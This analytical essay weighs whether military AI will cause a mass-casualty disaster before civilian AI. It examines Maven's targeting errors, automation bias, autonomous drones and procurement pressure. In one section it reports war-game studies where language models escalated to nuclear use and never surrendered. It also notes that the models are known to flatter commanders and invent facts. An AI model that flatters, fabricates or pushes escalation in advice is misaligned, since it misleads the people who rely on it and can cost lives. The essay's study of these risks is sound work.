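# Will military AI cause serious harm before civilian AI?

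## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones and break into enemy networks. Many writers on the subject therefore worry that the first large AI accident will happen in war, before anything comparable happens in a hospital, a bank or a power grid. Others think armed forces buy technology too slowly, and check their weapons too carefully, for that to happen. The two sides disagree about which harm will come first, but both can accept that military and civilian AI may each do serious harm eventually.

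"Military AI" means any AI system that armed forces use in operations, whoever built it. "AI" is itself a loose term. US law applies it to any machine-based system that can, for goals that people set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* quotes that wording in its account of an autumn 2026 Navy order, which requires staff to call the same technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

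### The argument and the objections

In numbered form the argument runs as follows.

1. Armed forces put AI into systems whose purpose is to kill and destroy, so an error can kill at once.
2. They use these systems against adversaries who try to deceive, jam and sabotage them.
3. War, or the fear of losing one, pushes them to field AI before it is ready.
4. Therefore the first AI disaster will come from military AI.

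Each premise has advocates. On lethality, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants. On enemies and haste, Cohen's *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* describes states that deploy immature weapons because fear of the capability is enough to deter an adversary. Such weapons are more prone to error and easier to sabotage. This pressure to move quickly is easy to find in current policy writing. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and urge the United States to start experimenting now, since Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine.

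Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Civilian AI has vastly more users than military AI, and therefore many more hours of use in which something can go wrong. The argument also needs to show that military AI is so much more dangerous per use that it outweighs this difference in scale. Most of the dispute is about how the danger per use compares, and listing the dangers of war cannot settle that.

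The argument faces four objections. First, armed forces buy slowly, so civilians may use comparable software, and suffer its failures, for years before soldiers get it. Bondar and Mande themselves complain that the US military begins with "grand integrating concepts" and then spends years pushing them toward the user. Second, armed forces test their weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that including a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in a weapon would greatly increase the testing required before anyone can use it. Third, armed forces have rules. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over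 the use of force. Fourth, deadly mistakes are common in war, and an army may record an AI failure as an ordinary loss.

That final objection does not refute the prediction. If the objection is right, a military disaster may well come first without anyone outside the armed forces knowing, and public records will never show which came first. Secrecy could also let a deliberate attack pass for an AI accident. In a scenario Cohen borrows, a Russian air-defence system near the Syrian-Turkish border shoots down a Turkish military plane, Moscow blames a malfunction in the system's autonomous monitoring software, and outsiders have no way to check.

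### Who expects which

Few authors argue outright that military AI will cause serious harm before civilian AI. Cohen comes close to the question in the *West Point Journal of Politics and Security* when she asks how the first international crisis over AI might begin. She names autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear forces and AI-enabled cyber weapons as the likely sources, but she says it is "impossible to pinpoint one scenario" and confines the study to "the military level only and not at the civil level". A crisis in her sense also need not kill many people, because her precedents include the Cuban Missile Crisis.

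Other writers forecast military harm without comparing it to harm from civilian AI. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, warns that "many more could die without new rules", and discusses only weapons. In the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (Schneider), the host sums up Horowitz's view that the real risks have less to do with killer drones than with "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

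A plain prediction that a civilian disaster will come first is just as hard to find. Writers on AI governance discuss civilian catastrophes as "warning shots", events that could frighten governments into action before something worse happens. They consider pandemics engineered with AI's help and cyberattacks on water or power, along with several military scenarios. But they want to know which event would change policy, and an early event might not. Horowitz and Kahn offer a reason why the two literatures rarely overlap. They argue that the debates over autonomous weapons and over the safety of the most advanced AI are "about different problems".

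### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A recent example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives into what it finds). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, that it can fly where jamming cuts off radio control, and that it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved.

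Autonomy of this sort is older than modern AI. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, dates from the early 1980s. When more missiles approach than a crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks them out and fires. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes older systems such as the Patriot air-defence missile as running on fixed if-then rules, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify completely. Engineers have no such assurance about a system that learns its behaviour from data. It therefore makes sense to treat a failure of the older weapons as a precedent for AI failure rather than an instance of it, although the broad wording of US law would blur the distinction.

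Decision-support systems sort intelligence, propose or rank targets, or advise commanders, but a person gives the order. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and supports targeting. US Central Command has used it during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and the Pentagon made it a formal program of record in March 2026. The typical danger of these systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has made that danger a public issue.

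Cyber tools manipulate or destroy code in an adversary's systems, including those that run its sensors and weapons. Stuxnet, the malicious program that disrupted uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is the classic cyber weapon, though it involved no AI of the present kind. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disrupted an operation in which attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, as an agent that carried out most of the intrusion by itself. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This makes it a borderline case of military AI, because such a group works for a government but may not belong to the armed forces.

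### The dispute over "autonomous weapon"

In early 2026 the meaning of the term became an issue in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. According to Human Rights Watch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 27 February that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI published its own restriction on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* judged this restriction weak, partly because the agreement refers to Directive 3000.09, which distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons but prohibits neither.

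Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon to vocabulary. Anthropic spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", which Human Rights Watch paraphrases as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon system", covers any weapon that doesn't need an operator to intervene after activation. The Phalanx fits the Pentagon's definition even though a sailor turns it on, but a literal reading of "no human involvement" would exclude it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, and that it depends on how people choose to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do.

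Anduril's Altius drones could count as autonomous weapons because of what they can do, but their users reportedly run them as semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what an operator has selected. According to Just Security, the drones can recognise targets, track them and coordinate attacks as a swarm, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement. The limits of "semi-autonomous" are also unclear, because the Pentagon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. If the formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives, the definition does not settle whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one, or who answers for a mistake. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* adds that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions,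 depending on the mode in which they operate.

Researchers also disagree about whether software that stays in the command post can be a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn insist that decision-support systems "are not weapon systems". Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover software that commands drones. They would count any program that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it sits in a munition or directs many of them.

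The United Nations has moved slightly toward the wider reading, perhaps by accident. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that begins with "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that earlier drafts required those components to be functionally integrated. Without that requirement, a sensor or a data-processing program might count as part of a weapon just because it can supply one with data. In November, the states concerned met in Geneva and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

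The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters less for deciding which disaster comes first than for interpreting the evidence. Both are military AI, and a catastrophic error in either would count, but confusing them makes reported incidents harder to assess. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, and some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often fails to establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

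### What counts as a disaster

From here on, an AI disaster means an unintended event that an AI system helped cause and that results in at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. These thresholds are a convention, and they exclude much real harm. For example, a targeting system that wrongly killed three people in each of fifty strikes would not count, because no single strike would be large enough.

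It also makes more sense to count only lasting losses toward the dollar figure. Cohen models war at machine speed on the flash crash of 2010, in which, on her account, trading algorithms caused a trillion-dollar market decline within minutes. Prices recovered most of that loss the same day. If such a paper loss counted as damage, and trading algorithms counted as AI, then civilian AI would have caused serious harm first, in 2010.

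The definition counts only unintended harm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years ago. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of such a launch that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. However disturbing, that is a weapon doing what its users wanted, so it would not count as an AI disaster even at a hundred times the scale. Civilian deaths that a commander foresees and accepts when ordering a strike are also excluded; they may be unlawful, but they are not accidents. A strike on people whom the attacker mistook for someone else does count. On the civilian side, the definition excludes a pandemic or blackout that someone deliberately causes with AI's help, because that is misuse.

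There are two ways to interpret "cause" in this claim. The stricter malfunction test requires the system's own error to be the main cause. The contribution test requires only that the system, or people's reliance on it, was one substantial cause among several.

An invented case shows how much they differ. A navy guards a strait with coastal missiles and with software that classifies ships from their radar tracks and radio transponders. During a week of alerts, a ferry with a dead transponder strays from its lane. The software displays "hostile, 70 per cent", which is accurate, because seven in ten ships with that reading in trials were hostile. The duty officer has ninety seconds to decide. He treats the reading as a certainty and fires without asking for a visual check, and 150 people drown.

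This is not an AI disaster on the malfunction test, because the software performed as its makers promised and the main cause was an officer who read 70 per cent as certainty. It is one on the contribution test, because he fired in reliance on the display. If the transponder had been working and the software had misread its signal as an enemy's, with 99 per cent on the screen, the sinking would be an AI disaster on both tests. If the officer had known the target was a ferry and wanted it sunk, it would be one on neither. A forecaster who predicted that a military disaster would come first could therefore be right on one test before such a disaster had happened on the other. The same test has to apply to civilian cases, because using a looser test for armies than for hospitals would decide the answer in advance.

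### Why "military" depends on use

AI could be classed as military or civilian by who builds it or by who uses it. Classing it by builder made sense when arms firms made weapons and software firms made office programs. It makes little sense now that Maven runs large language models alongside its image-recognition software and the Pentagon, according to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), believes it must have models like Anthropic's Claude "without guardrails". If Claude misread a report and a strike followed, it would be odd to count the deaths as a civilian AI accident just because Claude's maker also has civilian customers.

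AI therefore counts as military when it is used in military operations. The missile battery's ship-recognition software is military AI, but if a port authority used the same program to route traffic and a ferry struck a tanker, the disaster would be civilian. An army's payroll software also counts as civilian, because payroll is not an operation. This definition somewhat favours the claim, because when armed forces use a commercial model in operations, any harm its faults cause there counts as military. Civilian customers will share some of those faults. In such cases, which sector has a disaster first may depend less on how either builds its AI than on where the shared fault first occurs in a situation that can kill a hundred people.

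## Why might AI fail more often and more lethally in war?

Suppose an image-recognition program mistakes a farm truck for a military one. If the program runs inside a loitering munition that picks its own targets, that one mistake is enough to kill the people in the truck. If a transport ministry uses the same program to count vehicles in satellite photographs, the count for one road is off by one. For anyone to die as a result, the mistake would have to recur often enough to distort the totals, a planner would have to trust them, an engineer would have to approve a bad junction because of them, and a driver would have to crash there. The planner and the engineer would also have months to notice the error.

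Decision-support software falls between the weapon and the traffic count, because a wrong label kills someone only after an analyst accepts it, a commander approves the target and a crew fires. A single error in some civilian products can also kill, as when a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian. But the car will usually kill one person or a few, while a large bomb on the wrong building can kill a hundred. So the premise that military AI fails more lethally is strongest for the worst single errors. It is much weaker for military software as a whole, since a lot of it sorts text or plans deliveries.

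An AI system can label an object correctly and still contribute to a wrongful death. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into the Maven Smart System, detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

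If Barakat is right, the software correctly recognised a vehicle, and the mistake was about the people inside it. Better vehicle recognition would not have prevented that mistake. The software made the strike possible by showing the commander a vehicle he would otherwise have missed. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Most of what the public knows about the system's performance comes from her, so the many articles that repeat her figures are not independent confirmation.

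### How errors get through

The expected number of wrongful strikes in a campaign is the product of three quantities:

expected wrongful strikes = targets × share wrongly nominated × share of errors that review misses

Suppose that 2 per cent of 1,000 target nominations are wrong, which makes 20 errors. If reviewers miss 10 per cent of those errors, they let two through. If haste doubles the miss rate to 20 per cent, they let four through.

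The two rates are invented, but a thousand targets is a realistic number. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. A strike in the same campaign hit the school in Minab. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), puts the total at about 7,800 targets by late March. At the invented rates, that many targets would produce about 16 wrongful strikes, or 31 if haste doubled the misses.

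In practice the three quantities affect one another, because a force that handles more targets has less time for each. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Manson's estimate that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, a new target comes up every 17 seconds around the clock. If the number of targets rises fivefold and the share of missed errors doubles, wrongful strikes rise tenfold, from two a day to 20. Manson also describes a case of automation bias, in which an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic ended up clicking "accept" repeatedly, with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

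A large staff could review many targets in parallel, but militaries want the software partly because it needs fewer people. CSET's *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), from a research centre at Georgetown University, links to a report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had become as efficient at targeting artillery as the best American unit of recent times, with two thousand fewer service members. Checking did not necessarily get worse, because those two thousand may mostly have copied coordinates between systems, and software that does the copying leaves the remaining staff more time to think. The danger comes if commanders use the saved time to process more targets.

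Most wrongful strikes would not be AI disasters, since few would kill a hundred people. The formula therefore needs a fourth factor, the share of wrongful strikes that hit a crowded place. If that share is one in fifty, then at the unhurried rates we would expect 0.04 disasters from 1,000 targets and 0.4 from 10,000, which means about one chance in three of at least one. If the misses double, the chance is slightly better than even. These results are not a forecast, because real figures are public only for the first of the four factors. But they show that error rates that sound acceptable can add up to a serious risk over one long air campaign. The same four factors apply to civilian products, which are used far more often, but for most of them a far smaller share of errors can kill a crowd.

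### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

In the best-known comparison of Maven with people, described by Bloomberg in 2024, human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. These tests are now a poor guide to the software that US forces have used in Iran, but they contradict the common assumption that AI must already identify objects better than analysts do.

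Earlier figures appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy one week into the first combat trials in the Middle East at the end of 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, says more than half of the detections were wrong when special forces tried the software in Somalia at about the same time.

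Both figures could be correct, because "accuracy" can mean at least two things. If there are ten vehicles on a road and the software finds eight, its success rate is 80 per cent. But if it also labels twelve rocks as vehicles, 60 per cent of its 20 detections are wrong. A unit that fears an ambush cares most about the two missed vehicles, but the twelve rocks matter more for wrongful strikes, and a headline accuracy figure may leave them out.

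False detections remained common as the programme matured. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine's review of the same book, reports that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses and that in Afghanistan in 2018 the software mistook trees for people. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Over 100 square kilometres, that is a thousand false detections. If a tired analyst accepts 1 per cent of them, ten false targets move on to the next stage.

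Manson told The Wire China that Maven's own team had no baseline for human performance, so it could not easily say whether an algorithm was better or worse than an analyst. Its members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search areas that no human staff could cover and pass what it finds to a person for checking. A case that she described to Bateman, in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot, gives this argument some support. If the alternative is that nobody looks at all, a success rate of 60 per cent may be an improvement, provided that the person checking the results has time to do so.

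Low accuracy also provides some protection, because people stop using software that plainly doesn't work. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. So improving the software doesn't always reduce the risk of a wrongful strike. The risk may be highest when a system is accurate enough that its users stop checking it but still makes a significant number of errors.

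### Why the battlefield makes recognition harder

A system that learns from examples needs many that resemble the situations it will face. Civilian firms collect them through ordinary use, because every trip by a driverless car produces more film of roads. Armed forces have far less footage of combat, and much of what they film is lost. When Maven began, its team was allowed to search several years of drone video, but the recordings were stored in cupboards and were incompatible with current systems. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that when the team tried to build a program to hunt submarines, it found that the Navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission. Volunteers from the armed services labelled Maven's images inconsistently, and sometimes with obscenities, so the team turned to commercial firms. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of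 Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Even a large dataset may come from the wrong place. Algorithms that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people moved in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, they couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off, and The Wire China reports detection scores of 10 to 30 per cent. At sea, a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

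Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this weakness brittleness, meaning that performance drops sharply outside the training data, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. They add that careful preparation can make the problem worse. Suppose developers train a weapon on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, and adjust it after each trial. Each adjustment fits the software more closely to European conditions, so it may do worse in the tropics than it would have without the adjustments. The developers won't know, because they never tested it there.

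Civilian AI has the same weakness. A program that reads X-rays well in one hospital may do badly in the next, which has different machines and patients. But the second hospital can try the program on its own patients for a month before anyone relies on it. An army can't test a program in a war that hasn't started. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who argues that real battlefields will always be more varied than the data engineers use to build and verify a system.

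The mix of objects can change as well as their appearance, and this can make most of a program's alarms false even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose an air-defence program mistakes one in a thousand friendly aircraft for an enemy. If friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, nearly all of its alarms are genuine. If there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy, roughly the ratio behind the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, it produces four false alarms for each true one.

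Feedback is slower in war too. A delivery company learns within hours that its software sent a parcel to the wrong street. After an air strike, the attacker may never visit the site, the witnesses may be dead, and the first assessment may rely on the same cameras and algorithms that chose the target. Software that can't tell a burnt-out tank from a working one is no help in judging whether a strike succeeded. The Barisha case suggests that an army may also reject a survivor's correction.

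Enemy soldiers can also hide, build decoys or alter what a camera sees, which are difficulties that no hospital faces. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers did something similar, using a few stickers to make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit.

But armies at war can learn quickly. In Ukraine, the Americans gathered new satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had their contractors retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. The scores recovered, and on one day in 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 potential targets to the Ukrainians. The argument from unfamiliar conditions is therefore strongest at the start of a war or after a sudden change of theatre. By the third year of a conflict on the same front, the software may be well adapted to the conditions there. But forces also strike fastest in the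 opening days. The thousand targets of the first day in Iran came before anyone could have learned much from the results.

### One flaw in many weapons

Different people make different mistakes. If a nervous soldier mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle, the soldier at the next checkpoint may not. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that every copy of a program makes the same mistake under the same conditions, and keeps making it until someone steps in. He therefore measured the danger of an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before its operators regained control. That damage could be very large if a whole fleet had the same fault.

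The average number of errors does not show this difference. Suppose that a thousand drones each attack one target a day, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. If the errors are independent, about 20 drones will choose wrongly each day, and the number will almost never exceed 40. If the errors all depend on one hidden flaw that is triggered on one day in fifty, all thousand drones will choose correctly on 49 days and wrongly on the other. The average is 20 a day in both cases, but only the second can produce a catastrophe in an afternoon. A commander who had seen 49 days without an error would also have good reason to think the drones were safe.

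Maven is becoming a shared dependency of this kind. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that a licence of 1 October opened the platform to every Marine command, including the reserves. All US combatant commands already use it, and NATO has bought its own version. Maven has relied on few algorithms relative to its number of users. In 2021 and 2022, its team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

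Still, a flaw in one part of a shared platform need not affect everyone who uses it. Maven combines some 179 data feeds, and a weakness in the program that finds tanks would not affect a unit that tracks ships. A common system is also easier to repair, because one correction reaches every user. Driverless cars in a fleet also share a system, but carmakers can take them all off the road for a week while they look for a fault, which an army under attack may not be able to do with its own systems.

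How much this bears on which disaster comes first depends on what counts as one event. Small strikes spread over a campaign don't add up to an AI disaster, even if the same bug caused them all. But fifty drones attacking the wrong village in one operation and killing 150 people would be a disaster by any definition. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest for swarms and for massed strikes on a single list of targets.

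### Battles too fast for people

Two automated systems facing each other can escalate a conflict even if neither malfunctions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed system on a tense border that misclassifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire. If the other side had a similar system, it would detect real incoming fire and respond with something heavier. If each response takes two seconds and an officer needs a minute to understand what is happening, the systems will have fired thirty responses before anyone can order them to stop.

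Grey and Segerie stress that well-tested military AI systems can still produce a catastrophe when they interact. Writers on the subject call this a flash war, after the stock-market flash crash of 2010. Testing can't easily remove the risk, because enemies don't share their software for joint trials. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no neutral body can switch off both sides' weapons in a war.

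The comparison with automated trading does not hold for physical weapons. A trading program can easily send another order, but a gun runs out of ammunition, a missile battery needs reloading, and a drone has a limited range. An exchange between two border posts would probably end within minutes because both sides would have nothing left to fire. The flight time of long-range missiles also gives people a chance to intervene. A flash war is therefore more likely to begin as a bloody skirmish than as a world war, and what follows depends on how political leaders react. Grey and Segerie support the argument with a stock-market crash and cite no battle that escalated in this way, so it remains a warning about systems that states are starting to build.

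The same physical limits apply to swarms. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) argues that swarms of lethal drones are unlikely to be able to kill a million people in the near term. It starts from an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that an attack with 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 small drones and cost $40 million, if each drone costs $100, half of them fail and delivery doubles the price. That is about the price of one North Korean nuclear warhead, which other estimates put at $18 million to $53 million, so a swarm would not be an obvious bargain for a state that already has nuclear weapons. The smallest drones also have too little power, range and payload to do much beyond reconnaissance. Production was a further obstacle, as a 2019 forecast put worldwide military purchases of attack drones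 at only about 2,000 over the following decade.

Maas and colleagues raise several objections to their own case. One drone can carry a weapon that kills many people, although the supply of that weapon then becomes the limit. Prices may fall, and governments that fear a major war may expand production quickly. Production has since expanded on that scale, and airframes are no longer in short supply. Manson expected Ukraine and Russia to make about four million drones each in 2026. Most need a pilot, though, and she reported in March that automatic target recognition had not yet worked on the autonomous drones the Pentagon was developing.

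Limits on ammunition and range are good reasons to doubt that autonomous weapons will soon cause a global catastrophe, but they do much less to rule out a first disaster at the threshold of 100 deaths. On Aguirre's assumptions, an attack that kills 100 people takes 200 drones and $40,000. One heavy missile aimed at the wrong apartment block would also be enough.

### Language models in simulated crises

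Language models might also give commanders bad advice, particularly advice that escalates a conflict. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, copies of the same model governed eight fictional nations for 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated at some point, often through arms races and in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most prone to launch them.

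Those models are long out of date. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were much rarer. No model surrendered or fully gave in to an opponent's demands, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a test without a deadline would have understated its tendency to escalate.

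These results are easy to overstate. Rivera's simulation had no human players, so it can't support Grey and Segerie's claim that AI systems in such research consistently recommended more aggressive action than human strategists. The models in both studies also faced no real consequences, may have treated the exercise as fiction, and chose from options that the designers had written, including nuclear strikes. The figure of 95 per cent describes Payne's games, not the probability that a government advised by the same software would use a nuclear weapon.

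Simulations provide evidence that safety training doesn't make chatbots avoid nuclear weapons in every setting. Researchers can also repeat a game with one change, such as a deadline, and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real crisis. For a model to cause a nuclear disaster, people would still have to give it influence over decisions about using such weapons. According to Manson, language models have sped up the work around targeting decisions in Iran, but she doesn't describe them choosing whether to fight. It seems more likely that a staff officer will ask for options under time pressure and receive a list that favors force. GZERO Media notes that the US military knows the models tend to flatter, escalate and invent facts, but doesn't yet have sufficient fixes for any of these problems.

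### Does AI make war more precise?

Supporters of military AI disagree with the argument so far. In an extract from Manson's book that Breaking Defense (2026) published, they claim that algorithms will bring a precision that limits both civilian deaths and friendly fire. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and some commit crimes in that state, while a machine would not act out of revenge. Grey and Segerie describe the moral argument that if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer innocent people than a soldier, banning it would lead to more innocent deaths. They respond that the laws of war depend heavily on context, and that programmers have struggled to put even simple rules into code.

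Supporters can point to examples. As American forces prepared a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software found the man in less than one second. In 2021 a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul, and a member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if the project had put AI on drone cameras sooner. This is possible, but the shepherd is the better example, because the software did detect him and detecting him was all that was necessary. To prevent the Kabul strike, it would have had to correct what the Americans believed about the people they were watching, which object recognition does not do.

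There is little published evidence on the overall effect. Shabibi examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased afterward. This counts against claims that the benefit is proven, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The government keeps secret which strikes the algorithms assisted, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, which could by itself explain the increase.

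The argument about precision is also usually made about one strike at a time. If AI halves the civilians killed per strike but lets a force carry out five times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise to two and a half times their former level. Kraus says the net effect remains unclear partly because efficient targeting may tempt leaders to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk. The outcome depends on whether commanders use the new capacity to examine their existing targets more carefully or to add more. In Iran the United States added more, although a war against a large state would have required many targets anyway.

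Even if AI does reduce the total number of bystanders killed in war, the first AI disaster could still happen there. The total depends on how often ordinary strikes kill bystanders, so it could fall even if a single mistake killed hundreds of people. This could easily happen at sea. Manson told Bateman that planners expect to tolerate more recognition errors in the Pacific than in a city, because they assume that commercial ships will have had time to leave and that anything still in the area is probably hostile. Most errors there would sink an empty boat or nothing, so the average number of deaths per error would be low. But a ship that stayed behind, or never received the warning, could have several hundred people on board.

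Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, whom Brookings quotes, proposes that unmanned vehicles use "tactical patience" by moving closer to take a better look, even though the enemy will sometimes destroy them. Soldiers under threat often fire early because waiting could get them killed. A robot's one clear advantage over them is that it can wait, and using that advantage would make the claim of precision more credible. The proposal requires commanders who are willing to lose equipment and time to be sure of a target.

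## Does wartime urgency outweigh slow procurement?

A commander who waits for a closer look at a target needs superiors who will forgive the delay. But in 2026 the Pentagon's leaders repeatedly told their staff to treat delay itself as a danger. Those orders may not make the armed forces fast, because the Pentagon has a long record of ordering speed without achieving it.

### A year of orders to hurry

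The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people want. He told the department's AI office to get new commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks". Officials must report every month on how quickly the strategy's seven flagship projects deploy AI,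 but the strategy doesn't require similar reports on errors.

On 5 June President Trump gave similar orders to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting fast adoption first. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The stated aim of the purchasing reform is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, which implies that the public has access to better AI.

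Alongside faster purchasing, the memorandum requires reliable and controllable systems and orders officials to draw up standard methods for testing them. But draft testing methods were due on the same day as the new purchasing procedures, so agencies had to plan for faster buying before they knew which tests their purchases must pass. Some senior officers were more cautious than their political leaders. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into lethal operations, according to Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

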